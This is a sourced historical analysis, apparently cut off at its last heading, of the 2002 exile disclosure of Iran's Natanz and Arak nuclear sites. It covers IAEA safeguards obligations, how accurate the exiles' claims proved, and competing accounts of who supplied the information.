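# The 2002 Exile Disclosure of Natanz and Arak and the IAEA Inquiry That Followed

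## What inspectors could see in Iran before August 2002

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an organisation of Iranian exiles, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Six months later inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear material and facilities, reached Natanz. By November 2003 Iran had admitted to 18 years of undeclared work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The episode is relevant to how much exiles and whistleblowers can add to an inspection system, including one for any future international agreement on AI. Judging what the exiles added in 2002 requires knowing what information the inspectors already had and what Iran was obliged to tell them.

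### Enrichment and heavy water

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in a uranium bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a gas centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas when warmed, spins at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the axis comes out only very slightly richer in uranium-235, so operators link many centrifuges into cascades.

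An inspector in a half-built centrifuge hall cannot tell from the machines whether their owner intends to make reactor fuel or weapons material. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that centrifuges can produce both low enriched uranium (LEU, under 20% uranium-235), which is used in power reactors, and high enriched uranium (HEU, 20% or more), which can be used in a weapon. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Typical reactor fuel, at 4% uranium-235, has 24, and weapons material, at 90%, has about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed about five sixths of the unwanted atoms, and its operator can enrich the product further by feeding it back in or by reconnecting the cascades.

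Heavy water is used in a different route to a weapon, through plutonium. It is water whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, and it slows the neutrons in a reactor while absorbing so few of them that the reactor can run on natural, unenriched uranium. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, the other material from which states make nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service judges that spent fuel from the reactor Iran went on to build at Arak would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. But the plutonium must first be separated from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing, and the Service knows of no evidence that Iran has had a plant for it. A state with a heavy water plant therefore still needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to obtain plutonium for a bomb.

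### The accounts Iran had to keep

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to accept inspection under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), came into force on 15 May 1974. Its stated objective was to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use. The main method was accounting. Iran would keep accounts of its nuclear material and send them to the IAEA, and inspectors would check them against what they could measure.

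The full accounts covered uranium only once it was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they left out ore in a mine or mill. From that point, Iran had to report every change in its stock, such as an import or a loss, within thirty days of the end of the month in which it happened. It also had to give advance notice of larger imports. The threshold was one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. For natural uranium, the agreement multiplies the weight in kilograms by 0.0001, so ten tonnes make one effective kilogram. An import of two tonnes therefore required no advance notice, though Iran still had to report it afterwards.

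On a routine inspection, inspectors could examine only the records and the "strategic points" that Iran and the Agency had agreed on beforehand. If the Agency thought Iran's information was inadequate, it could seek a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the government first and needed its agreement to enter a new location. If Iran refused, the dispute could go to arbitration or to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-state policymaking body, which could call on Iran to act without delay if it found the matter essential and urgent.

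Iran's safeguards agreement covered all the nuclear material in the country, declared or not. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA could inspect and monitor only what the government had declared. On paper, the Agency could also use special inspections to look for a hidden plant. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written largely at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) found that the Agency rarely used this power, partly because the threshold for asking seemed high. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to such inspections but said in the same decision that it expected them "only … on rare occasions".

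### When Iran had to mention a new plant

Iran's safeguards agreement required it to give the IAEA design information for any nuclear facility it built: the facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, and the path that nuclear material would take through it. The information was due "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", and the agreement left the exact deadline to a second document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the arrangements in force from 1976 set that deadline at 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. A 1992 IAEA paper, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, put the notice states usually gave in practice at between 180 and 30 days.

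Under the 180-day rule, a state could build an enrichment plant and install and connect its centrifuges without telling the IAEA, provided that it gave notice 180 days before the first uranium went in. Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that the smaller of two enrichment plants at Natanz would begin operating that June. If the first uranium was also due to go in that June, Iran had to give notice by December 2002, four months after the exiles' press conference. An unannounced building site at Natanz in August 2002 was therefore not in itself proof of a breach.

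The IAEA had tried to close this gap a decade earlier. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, which had the same type of safeguards agreement as Iran, had run a secret nuclear weapon programme that the Agency had failed to detect, with some of the work in buildings next to ones under inspection. That November the IAEA's secretariat proposed that states submit preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a plant. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the proposal was meant to make it harder for a state to ready a plant for operation without the Agency's knowledge, to remove doubt about whether the state intended to put the plant under safeguards, and to give the Agency time to plan its inspections.

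The 1992 version required a state to provide the basic facts about a plant when it decided to build it, a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began, and a second questionnaire describing the plant as built at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The last of these deadlines came from the old version. The Board asked all states with comprehensive agreements to adopt the change, which later documents call modified Code 3.1. Under Iran's agreement, any change to the Subsidiary Arrangements needed Iran's consent, which it gave on 26 February 2003, days after the first visit to Natanz. Had Iran consented in 1992, it would have been obliged to tell the IAEA about Natanz before construction began, and silence alone would have breached that obligation.

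Neither version of the rule covered the heavy water plant at Arak. The safeguards agreement defines a facility as a reactor, a plant for converting, enriching, reprocessing or making fuel from nuclear material, a separate store, or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of such material. Heavy water contains no uranium or plutonium, so a plant that produces it fits none of these descriptions. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that states with agreements like Iran's do not have to declare such plants. It took the same view of workshops that make centrifuge parts. Iran could therefore have run the Arak plant for years without declaring it and still complied with the agreement.

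### The Additional Protocol and information from outside

Earlier notice of new plants helps only if the state gives it. To help inspectors detect what a state does not declare, the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol, and the Board approved the model text in May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe far more of its nuclear activity, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit whole sites rather than only agreed points and, under certain conditions, places elsewhere in the country. They can also take environmental samples outside declared facilities, swiping surfaces for microscopic particles that show which nuclear material has been present.

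The Additional Protocol did not apply in Iran in 2002. Iran signed it on 18 December 2003 (IAEA, 2025) and then applied it voluntarily until February 2006. In June 2003 the IAEA told its Board that without such a protocol it had limited ability to give credible assurances about undeclared activities, particularly in states with extensive nuclear programmes like Iran's.

During the reforms after Iraq, the IAEA also considered whether it could act on tips. In a November 1991 paper, the secretariat argued that information from outside the safeguards system could justify a special inspection. It named scientific journals, export records and what states had collected "through national means", which includes spying. It also proposed a small unit under the Director General to assess the information received. Member states split over the use of intelligence, and the Board left the subject out of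 its February 1992 decision, which drew complaints from Germany and Belgium. The German delegate maintained that the Director General had the authority and the duty to use all available information, whatever its source, after assessing it critically. France read the text in much the same way, while other states spoke only of "additional information". So by 2002 the Board had not expressly told the IAEA to act on a claim made by exiles at a press conference, but no clear rule barred it from doing so.

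### What Iran had declared, and what others suspected

In September 2002 the IAEA had ten Iranian facilities on its list, none of them at Natanz or Arak. One was the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Two were in Tehran: a research reactor and a facility for producing radioisotopes. The other seven were at Esfahan: four small reactors and test assemblies (one of which Iran had already decommissioned), two laboratories for fuel and uranium chemistry, and the Uranium Conversion Facility, which Iran had declared in 2000 and was still building.

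The conversion plant's products would include UF6, which has little use except as feed for enrichment, yet Iran had declared no enrichment plant. Anyone in Vienna who read the file could see this gap in the fuel cycle. There were innocent explanations, since Iran might have meant to send the gas abroad for enrichment, or to build its own plant later and declare it on time. One of the small reactors at Esfahan used heavy water, but this was a much weaker hint, because research on that scale doesn't require a heavy water production plant.

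The Congressional Research Service describes several decades of widespread concern that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons, and it cites former US officials who said the United States already knew of at least some of the activities the exiles made public. The IAEA was also pursuing a lead on uranium that another state had shipped to Iran in 1991. It asked the supplier repeatedly, but the supplier confirmed the shipment only shortly before Iran acknowledged it in February 2003. It is unclear when those enquiries began, but they show that confirming a suspicion could be slow when the Agency depended on governments.

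### The exiles

The NCRI is the political front of the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), whose name means "People's Mujahideen of Iran". Most of what follows comes from The Intercept's *Defectors Tell of Torture and Forced Sterilization in Militant Iranian Cult*, an investigation by an American news site that is plainly hostile to the group. The investigation dates the MEK's founding to 1963. The MEK began as an armed revolutionary movement against the shah, and in the 1970s it assassinated Iranian officials and several Americans. It supported the 1979 revolution but lost the power struggle that followed. Ayatollah Khomeini's new government barred it from elections and declared it an enemy of the state. In the summer of 1981, MEK operatives bombed a government building, killing more than 70 people.

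The MEK then lost most of the sympathy it still had in Iran by siding with Saddam Hussein during the Iran-Iraq War. In 1986 thousands of its members regrouped at Camp Ashraf, a base in Iraq. Two years later they drove almost 200 kilometres into Iran with Iraqi tanks and air support, but they were ambushed and lost thousands of fighters. The group still aimed to overthrow the Islamic Republic after that defeat, and it went on to lobby Western politicians to accept it as an alternative government.

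When the NCRI addressed the Washington press in August 2002, it did so as the front of the MEK, which the United States listed as a foreign terrorist organisation from 1997 to 2012. The delisting is a poor guide to the group's reliability. It followed an expensive lobbying campaign, and Daniel Benjamin, a State Department counterterrorism official who took part in the decision, told The Intercept that the delisting was meant to settle the group's status as American forces left Iraq.

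Six former members, several of them once senior, told the same reporters that the organisation cut people off from their families, tortured dissenters and pressed women into sterilisation. The reporters could not verify every detail, but the accounts broadly agreed, and leaked Iranian intelligence documents confirmed several of the claims. The MEK did not answer the reporters' questions, and one of its officials dismissed the article before publication as propaganda. The group's secrecy matters as much as its violence when assessing its nuclear claims. Few members left, and fewer still could speak freely, so an outsider had little chance of finding and questioning the source of a given claim.

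The MEK tried to gather information inside Iran. The Intercept's *A Black and Shameful Record* describes Iranian intelligence cables from 2013 to 2015, which include the case of a caller who posed as a Tehran reporter and rang numbers in Gilan province to ask about the price of bread. Iran's intelligence ministry identified him as an MEK supporter abroad. But asking about bread prices is very different from gathering information about a centrifuge hall, and the cables date from more than a decade after the press conference.

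## What the exiles said on 14 August 2002 and how much was right

Alireza Jafarzadeh, the NCRI's representative in the United States, presented the claims to reporters in Washington. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002), he credited the findings to an NCRI committee on defence and strategy, working with the MEK's command inside Iran. He cited no document and named no witness, but he gave many details, most of which outsiders could in principle check.

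### The two sites

According to Jafarzadeh, the Natanz site was on the old road between Kashan and Natanz, 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan and opposite the village of Deh-Zireh. He said the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which ran the state nuclear programme, was building it under the supervision of the Supreme National Security Council and passing it off as a desert eradication project. Two contractors, Jahad-Towseh and Towseh-Sakhteman, had begun work two years earlier and were due to finish the buildings in another three months, after which the technical equipment would be installed.

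The project obtained what it needed through a front company, Kala-Electric, which had an office at 33 Fifteenth Street, Seyed-Jamal-Eddin-Assad Abadi Avenue, Tehran. Its director, Dawood Agha-Jani, also headed the Natanz project and dealt only with the office of Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization.

Jafarzadeh also said that the Kashan governor's office, which had authority over the site, had fallen out with the Atomic Energy Organization because nobody would give it information about the project. The deputy governor general of Isfahan province had come to visit but could not get in. According to Jafarzadeh, Mir-Hossein Moussavi, a former prime minister, had toured the site in early August for the Supreme National Security Council. If that is true, the exiles' information was at most two weeks old.

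On Arak, Jafarzadeh described a "heavy water project" in the Khondaub area, under construction since 1996. It was known as the Qatran Workshop and stood near the bank of the Qara-Chai river because it needed a lot of water. Its front company was the Mesbah Energy Company, at 77 Armaghan Gharbi, across from Mellat Park in Tehran. He named Daryoush Sheibani as the company's chief executive, Behnam Asgarpour as the operational manager on site, and Mohammad Qannadi as the official who supervised the project. He said that the state planning organisation did not oversee the budget and that the Atomic Energy Organization's own personnel office did not recognise the project.

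### The rest of the statement

Accounts of the press conference usually leave out the rest of what Jafarzadeh said. He listed other nuclear centres, including some that the IAEA already inspected, and described how a five-tonne steam container had exploded at a centre in Karaj in February 2001 after a careless switch from diesel to natural gas. He also said that Iran had run several nuclear projects for military purposes since 1983 and that, at its current pace, it would be able to carry out a nuclear test "in the next several years".

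Jafarzadeh offered as evidence of intent a remark from a recent closed session of the Supreme National Security Council, that "access to nuclear bomb is the most important guarantor of our survival". The sentence introducing the quotation in the published English text has no subject, so the speaker is unclear. Jafarzadeh also named three scientists, two Russians and a Ukrainian, who he said were hired individually by Iran after it failed to get official Russian help with putting nuclear warheads on missiles.

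About a third of the text concerns chemical and biological weapons. Jafarzadeh declared "with certainty" that Iran was among the region's largest producers and holders of biological weapons. He said that it had stocks of the nerve agents tabun, sarin and soman, and that the Revolutionary Guards had re-formed a chemical warfare brigade, based at a barracks in Boroujerd. He named the Hungarian manufacturer that had supposedly repaired corroded equipment at a plant south of Tehran. He was as specific and confident about these claims as he was about Natanz.

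### Claims and findings

The table below compares the nuclear claims mainly with the IAEA's report of June 2003, which covers the first visit to Natanz and the months after it. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) gives the site's location. Albright and Hinderstein worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington organisation that promotes nonproliferation. The finding on Saghand, in Yazd province, comes from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). "Not tested" means that none of these sources reports an independent check.

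| Claim on 14 August 2002 | Later finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Iran was secretly building a nuclear facility at Natanz | In February 2003 Iran declared two enrichment plants there, both under construction, and the IAEA's Director General visited them | Right |
| The site lay 40 km south-east of Kashan | Analysts placed it about 40 km south-east of Kashan | Right |
| Iran was building a heavy water project at Arak | Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building a heavy water production plant there | Right |
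| The IAEA did not know of the two projects | In September 2002 the IAEA asked Iran whether the press reports of both were true | Probably right |
| "Kala-Electric" was a front company that served Natanz | Iran admitted that the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts | Partly right |
| The Natanz buildings would be finished in three months, and equipment would follow | In February 2003 the smaller plant was nearly complete and held over 100 centrifuge casings, but the larger one was still under construction | Partly right |
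| Iran had an active nuclear "research center" at Saghand | Iran announced in February 2003 that it would mine uranium there | Partly right |
| Iran would be able to test a nuclear weapon within several years | No test followed in those years, and the main centrifuge hall at Natanz stood empty well after 2002 | Wrong on timing |
| Building began in 2000 at Natanz and in 1996 at Arak | No independent date | Not tested |
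| Natanz had a desert project as its cover, and the Kashan governor's office quarrelled over it | No finding | Not tested |
| Mesbah Energy ran the Arak project; the named managers and Tehran addresses | No finding | Not tested |
| Iran had pursued nuclear projects for military purposes since 1983 | The June 2003 report reaches no conclusion on intent | Not tested |
| Iran had hired three named scientists from Russia and Ukraine | No finding | Not tested |
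| Iran made and stored chemical and biological weapons | Outside the IAEA's remit | Not tested |

The exiles' two central claims were right, and none of the checked details about the sites themselves was badly wrong. That is a good result for a group with an obvious motive to exaggerate. But their success rate on the checked claims is a poor estimate of their success rate on all of them, because inspectors pursued what they could visit and had some reason to visit, such as buildings and workshops. Claims about what was said in closed meetings are harder to check and may never be confirmed.

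The untested details most closely related to the confirmed ones seem to deserve more credit. Someone who knew of Kala-Electric's connection with Natanz probably knew who ran it. The chemical and biological claims gain much less credibility from the confirmed details, since nothing suggests that they came from the same people. Their many names and places are also weak support, because a fabricator can supply these as easily as an honest informant.

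Jafarzadeh described Kala-Electric as an office that Iran used as cover for equipping Natanz. The Wisconsin Project identifies it with Kalaye Electric, which turned out to have a workshop where Iran made centrifuge parts. Jafarzadeh did not mention the workshop, which was the most important thing about the company. His lead was still valuable, because environmental samples from the workshop later helped to discredit Iran's account of its centrifuge work.

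Jafarzadeh forecast that Iran would be able to conduct a nuclear test, so the lack of a test does not by itself prove him wrong. But he was too pessimistic about the timing. The New Zealand Herald describes a later tour on which President Mohammad Khatami took journalists two levels underground at Natanz and showed them a vast, empty hall meant for 50,000 centrifuges.

The 1983 date is close to the mid-1980s start of centrifuge work that Iran eventually conceded, and much closer than Iran's initial claim that research had begun about five years before 2003. But in that admission Iran never conceded a military purpose, which was the substance of what Jafarzadeh alleged.

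### What the exiles called Natanz

Analysts most often fault the exiles for misidentifying Natanz. This criticism goes back at least to December 2002, when Albright and Hinderstein wrote in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* that the group had said the site had a "fuel fabrication facility". They thought a gas centrifuge plant was more likely. In February 2003 the Institute for Science and International Security repeated that the exiles had called Natanz a fuel fabrication plant, and credited the IAEA with working out that it was for enrichment.

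A fabrication plant turns uranium that already has the right share of uranium-235 into reactor fuel. It cannot raise that share, so anyone who took Natanz for a fabrication plant would have missed the reason to worry about it.

But in his published remarks, Jafarzadeh never said what Natanz was for. He called it a "nuclear facility" and a "top secret" project, and listed who was building it and who had visited. Neither "fabrication" nor "enrichment" appears in the text in connection with the site.

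The published remarks are not a complete record of the day, however. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a press report published the next day, attributes to NCRI officials the claim that Natanz was "a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab". It also reports Jafarzadeh's explanation that heavy water from Arak could support reactors capable of making material for weapons. Neither statement appears in the published text, so the exiles evidently told reporters things they left out of it, probably including the description of Natanz as a "fuel production" plant.

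The National Council of Resistance of Iran's next publication, *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (dated 1 December 2002), repeats most of the August text but adds the claim that Iran built Natanz "for the production of nuclear fuel and supplying the reactors". This fits poorly with the paper's opening, which calls Natanz and Arak "nuclear weapons program sites".

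The exiles most likely described Natanz as a fuel production plant from the start. That description was vague but not false, since enrichment is a step in producing fuel for most power reactors, and Iran itself said that it wanted Natanz for fuel. "Fabrication" is a narrower term, and it does not appear in the August text, the December paper or Al Bawaba's report. Albright and Hinderstein may have used another NCRI statement. If they did not, their paraphrase introduced the error.

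Other accounts err in the exiles' favour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says the group announced "an underground uranium enrichment facility" in August 2002, which is more than the published remarks or Al Bawaba's report support. The confusion is understandable, because the exiles themselves used the word "enrichment" once others had established it. In footage that Reuters filmed in July 2003, almost five months after Iran declared the plants to the IAEA, Jafarzadeh refers to the "uranium enrichment facility in Natanz". Anyone who interprets the August 2002 statement in light of later ones will overestimate what the exiles knew then, or at least what they were willing to say.

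The exiles' August remarks do not include the word "underground", yet the IAEA says it asked Aghazadeh that September about "a large underground nuclear related facility at Natanz", as reported in the media in August. The exiles may have mentioned this detail to reporters, or the Agency may have learned it elsewhere by then. The exiles first described the underground site in detail in the December paper, which listed two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, some eight metres below ground, under 2.5 metres of concrete.

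Khatami's later tour confirmed that Iran had put a huge centrifuge hall below ground. The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) was much less accurate about the size of the whole site. It gave 100,000 hectares, equal to a square more than 30 kilometres on each side, while the New Zealand Herald put the site at 450 hectares. The larger figure might describe a wider restricted zone, but the NCRI wrote that barbed wire protected the whole area, which makes a mistake more likely.

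### The plant and the reactor at Arak

A second common error concerns Arak. The exiles exposed a plant for producing heavy water there, but the Christian Science Monitor, like many later summaries, says they exposed "a heavy water reactor at Arak". The August remarks refer only to a heavy water project. The December paper describes equipment for producing heavy water, none of which belongs to a reactor. In tall towers with perforated trays, water picks up deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, from hydrogen sulphide gas, and is then distilled to 99.8% purity.

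Arak had no reactor in August 2002. Iran first told the IAEA that it intended to build one in a letter of 5 May 2003, and it planned to start construction in 2004. The IR-40 would be a research reactor with a thermal power of 40 megawatts, running on natural uranium and using heavy water both to slow neutrons and to carry away heat. Iran said it was for research, training and producing radioisotopes. A US State Department official told the Arms Control Association in June 2003 that the reactor might be part of a weapons programme, since it was too small to contribute much to civilian energy.

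The mix-up affects what Iran can fairly be accused of. Iran would have had to declare a reactor before loading fuel, but it had no duty to declare the plant the exiles revealed.

The plant was still strong evidence that a reactor would follow. Albright and Hinderstein reasoned in December 2002 that neither the power reactor at Bushehr nor Iran's research reactors could justify it. They looked for a reactor that would, finished or under construction, and found none. According to *Arak*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department also knew of no heavy water reactor in Iran except the small one at Esfahan. The exiles deserve credit for revealing the plant, but Iran disclosed the reactor itself in its letter in May.

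### Details that no photograph could show

The details given in August could have been learned in different ways. A satellite image can show where a site is, how far construction has progressed and whether halls are being built underground. For Arak, an image could also reveal the site's purpose. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* notes that Albright and Hinderstein identified the heavy water plant by interpreting photographs, but needed "other sources" as well for Natanz.

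No image could have shown that Agha-Jani ran both Kala-Electric and the Natanz project, or that the company kept an office on Fifteenth Street. Nor could an image have revealed the desert cover story, Moussavi's visit or the quarrel in Kashan. Somebody had to talk, obtain papers or listen in on conversations. The claim that the personnel office did not recognise the Arak project is the kind of detail a clerk might notice.

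The Natanz details also include much about administration but nothing about engineering. An official in Kashan or an employee of one of the contractors could have known most of them without knowing what the buildings were for, which would explain why Jafarzadeh did not state their function in his text. This is only a guess, because whoever supplied the information could equally have known about the centrifuges and withheld that part.

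Philip Reeker, a US State Department spokesman, said on 14 August that he could not comment on the group's accusations because they involved intelligence matters. A spokesman could give that answer whether his government believed the accusations, doubted them or had never come across them, so it did not confirm them.

The Department said much more publicly in December, after Albright and Hinderstein had published their satellite images. Boucher (2002), in *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program*, told reporters that Iran's nuclear and other weapons programmes were "well known" and that the US view of them rested on "hard evidence". He also accused Iran of burying and hardening parts of the Natanz and Arak sites to conceal them. His remarks do not establish whether Washington had known of either site before Jafarzadeh named them.

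## Who supplied the information

Accounts of the episode often conflate three questions: whether Washington already knew of Natanz and Arak, who told the IAEA about the sites, and who told the exiles. An answer to one settles little about the others. For example, American analysts could have found Natanz on satellite images in 2001, and the exiles could have heard of it from a building worker in Kashan. Even if a foreign intelligence service did brief the exiles, a different service may have found the site first or briefed the IAEA.

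### What Washington knew

The best evidence of early US knowledge of the sites is an article by Mark Hibbs in the trade journal Nuclear Fuel, published on 23 December 2002. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, reproduces its main passage in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). Western officials told Hibbs that for about a year analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been "hardening suspicions" about an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. The analysts relied partly on high-resolution reconnaissance images, and information about Iran's purchases supported their interpretation.

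This would put the start of American suspicion around the end of 2001, about eight months before the press conference. Hibbs did not name the officials, and they had a motive to claim foresight, since the exiles and then Albright and Hinderstein had already gone public. But the article appeared two months before any inspector reached Natanz, so the officials cannot have used the IAEA's findings there to backdate their suspicions.

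Later statements by American officials are less specific. On 5 February 2004 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, defended his agencies' work on Iraq in a speech at Georgetown University. In a short aside on Iran, he called it "flat wrong" to suggest that the Iranian opposition's reports of "last year" had surprised American intelligence, but said he could not go into detail (Tenet 2004, *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Taken literally, "last year" meant 2003, when the exiles were still making claims. Tenet probably meant Natanz, but his wording leaves this uncertain, and quotations tend to obscure this uncertainty. *Exiles and Iran Intel*, a 2005 post by the arms control analyst Paul Kerr, quotes the sentence without "last year".

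In 2005, according to Kerr, intelligence sources made the broader claim to Newsweek that US agencies had given policymakers the same information "in classified form" well before the exiles went public. In a second Newsweek article that May, which Lewis quotes, current and former senior officials said the same about all the MEK's major revelations and added that the earlier reports had come "from other sources". If that is right, the agencies had more than an early copy of the MEK's own material, though they may have learned of the sites from an ally's intelligence service rather than finding them themselves.

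According to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2005), President George W. Bush told reporters on 16 March 2005 that Iran's programme came to light because "a dissident group pointed it out to the world". This seemed to contradict his own officials, but Bush was contrasting the exiles with Iran's failure to report its own activities, and "to the world" describes publication, which nobody disputes. He would also have had little reason, in a quick summary for the press, to mention what his agencies had collected in secret.

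Lewis suggests a partial explanation of how the United States could have known. Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* reported that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold Iran centrifuge technology, and the Americans left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Tenet had already said in his Georgetown speech that American spies had penetrated the network over several years.

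An informant among the suppliers could have revealed that Iran was buying centrifuges, but would have been less likely to know where Iran meant to install them. To learn that, the analysts would have needed satellite images or somebody inside the country. Lewis also relies on a series of official US reports from before August 2002, which warned that Iran was using its civilian programme to justify acquiring the means to make fissile material. The same gap weakens this evidence, because the reports show that the US government suspected a programme, but not that it knew of a building site near Kashan.

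Even so, the evidence of American knowledge, taken as a whole, is hard to explain away. Hibbs's sources described that knowledge within months of the press conference, and Tenet gave a version of the same account under his own name. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much the analysts knew and how sure they were.

### What the IAEA had received

Hibbs's sources also said that "about six months ago" the IAEA had received a limited part of the American findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites. Six months before 23 December is late June 2002, so the exiles could have spoken first only if the estimate was wrong by more than seven weeks. That's possible with a phrase like "about six months", but Lewis adds that Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, confirmed the interval to the Associated Press that December. ElBaradei headed the organisation that received the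 information, so he is a better witness on this point than any unnamed official. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said in March 2003 that the United States had shared intelligence with the IAEA, but Kerr does not report that he gave a date.

According to Hibbs, the Agency assigned a few staff in Vienna to compare the American data with commercial satellite photographs. They seem to have learned little about what was inside the buildings. In Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006), Kerr quotes a further passage in which one official expected that an enrichment plant at Natanz would need "a number of years at least" before it could run. Another worried that ElBaradei would travel there and find empty halls. After the visit, a State Department official told Kerr that the Agency's people were "taken aback" by how advanced the plant was. American analysts either did not know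 how far Iran had got or did not tell the Agency.

An early American briefing would also explain why the Agency asked Iran that September about an "underground" facility, when the exiles' published remarks had not mentioned that detail. Staff who had spent the summer looking at photographs of the excavation would have known the facility was underground. The Agency could raise the question without revealing what a member state had supplied by attributing it to press reports. This is an inference, since reporters may have heard the detail from the exiles.

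None of this is evidence of where the exiles got their information, because the United States could have briefed the IAEA in June and had nothing to do with the press conference in August.

### The MEK's own network

The exiles have always said they found the sites themselves. In August 2002 Jafarzadeh credited the MEK's command inside Iran, and the group still describes its sources in much the same way. *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime’s Terror Network* (2025), a press notice on an unrelated matter from NCRI-US, the council's Washington office, attributes the new material to the MEK's network in Iran, "including from inside the regime's entities".

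The claim serves the group's interests. Thomas (2025), in the Congressional Research Service report *The Mojahedin-e-Khalq (MEK) or People’s Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI)*, notes that the MEK cites its domestic sources on the nuclear programme as proof that it has support in Iran. He finds no reliable information on what support it has. Some commentators accept the group's argument. *The Iran Threat*, an article on the website of the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, treats the Natanz disclosure as a sign that the MEK still has supporters in the country. But the disclosure shows this only if the MEK's supporters were the source, which is disputed.

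Much better evidence comes from an enemy of the MEK, Hassan Rowhani (now usually spelled Rouhani), who later became Iran's president. In 2004 he was secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and Iran's chief nuclear negotiator. That autumn he gave a long talk to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, a body of senior officials. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, publishes an extract, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and the IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rowhani, 2004), and dates it to 1 November 2004.

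In a passage that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, Rowhani told the council that the MEK was one of several sources that led to the discovery of Natanz. The MEK had "comings and goings in the area", realised that something was happening there, got close to the site and took pictures. It also got information out of people by telephone. "One or two employees" of the atomic energy organisation were spying for other countries and had photographed the excavation and later construction. Foreign governments also used satellites.

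Rowhani was well placed to know this. *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* (Kane 2006), a study of the speech, notes that he had been the council's secretary for about 16 years and that President Khatami was in the audience. He had no obvious reason to tell colleagues that an outlawed group had reached a secret site with a camera. He did have an interest in how the nuclear file looked, since the speech defended his policy of cooperating with the IAEA. The text was published only in September 2005, in a journal he edited, after a rival faction had won the presidency, and he could have changed it before then. But neither defending his policy nor any political purpose in publishing the speech would have required him to invent the MEK's visits.

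The more serious limitation is that Rowhani gave no dates. The MEK published a far more detailed description of Natanz in December 2002, and its people could have taken their photographs that autumn, after the press conference. He also did not say what first drew them to the area. Elsewhere in the speech, he told a member who thought Iran should have kept everything secret that this had been the intention, but "the spies exposed it", without specifying which spies.

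His description fits what the exiles announced in August. People who talk to locals and call offices learn names, addresses and official quarrels more easily than engineering details. The MEK supporter who rang people in Gilan a decade later used the same technique. However, Rowhani mentioned in passing a plan to build a wheat silo in the area, apparently as a cover story, while Jafarzadeh had spoken of a desert eradication project. Iran may have used both.

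Sceptics doubt that the MEK had the contacts. Wayne White, a former deputy director in the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the journalist Gareth Porter that he found it "very hard to believe" that Iran had not rooted the group's supporters out of its bureaucracy. Porter (2008), in *Iran Nuke Laptop Data Came from Terror Group*, uses this as evidence against the MEK's account. But White was judging how likely it was that the group had a network of moles, and the methods that Rowhani described required only people willing to drive past a site and make telephone calls.

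A better reason for doubt is the group's record after 2002. The IAEA visited three places at an industrial complex in Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, that the NCRI had identified as a secret nuclear site. Inspectors saw no work they could link directly to enrichment, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material. In April 2005 an IAEA official told Kerr that none of the group's later reports had led the Agency to conclusive evidence. This is roughly the record one would expect if somebody else had supplied the information behind the group's one great success. But one would also expect it if Iran tightened its security after August 2002, or if few other sites as large as Natanz were left to find.

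Porter also cites an IAEA official who said in 2007 that nearly all the intelligence the Agency had received since 2002 had "proved to be wrong". The official was describing intelligence from all sources, so the remark does not show how accurate the MEK's own information was.

### A tip from Israel

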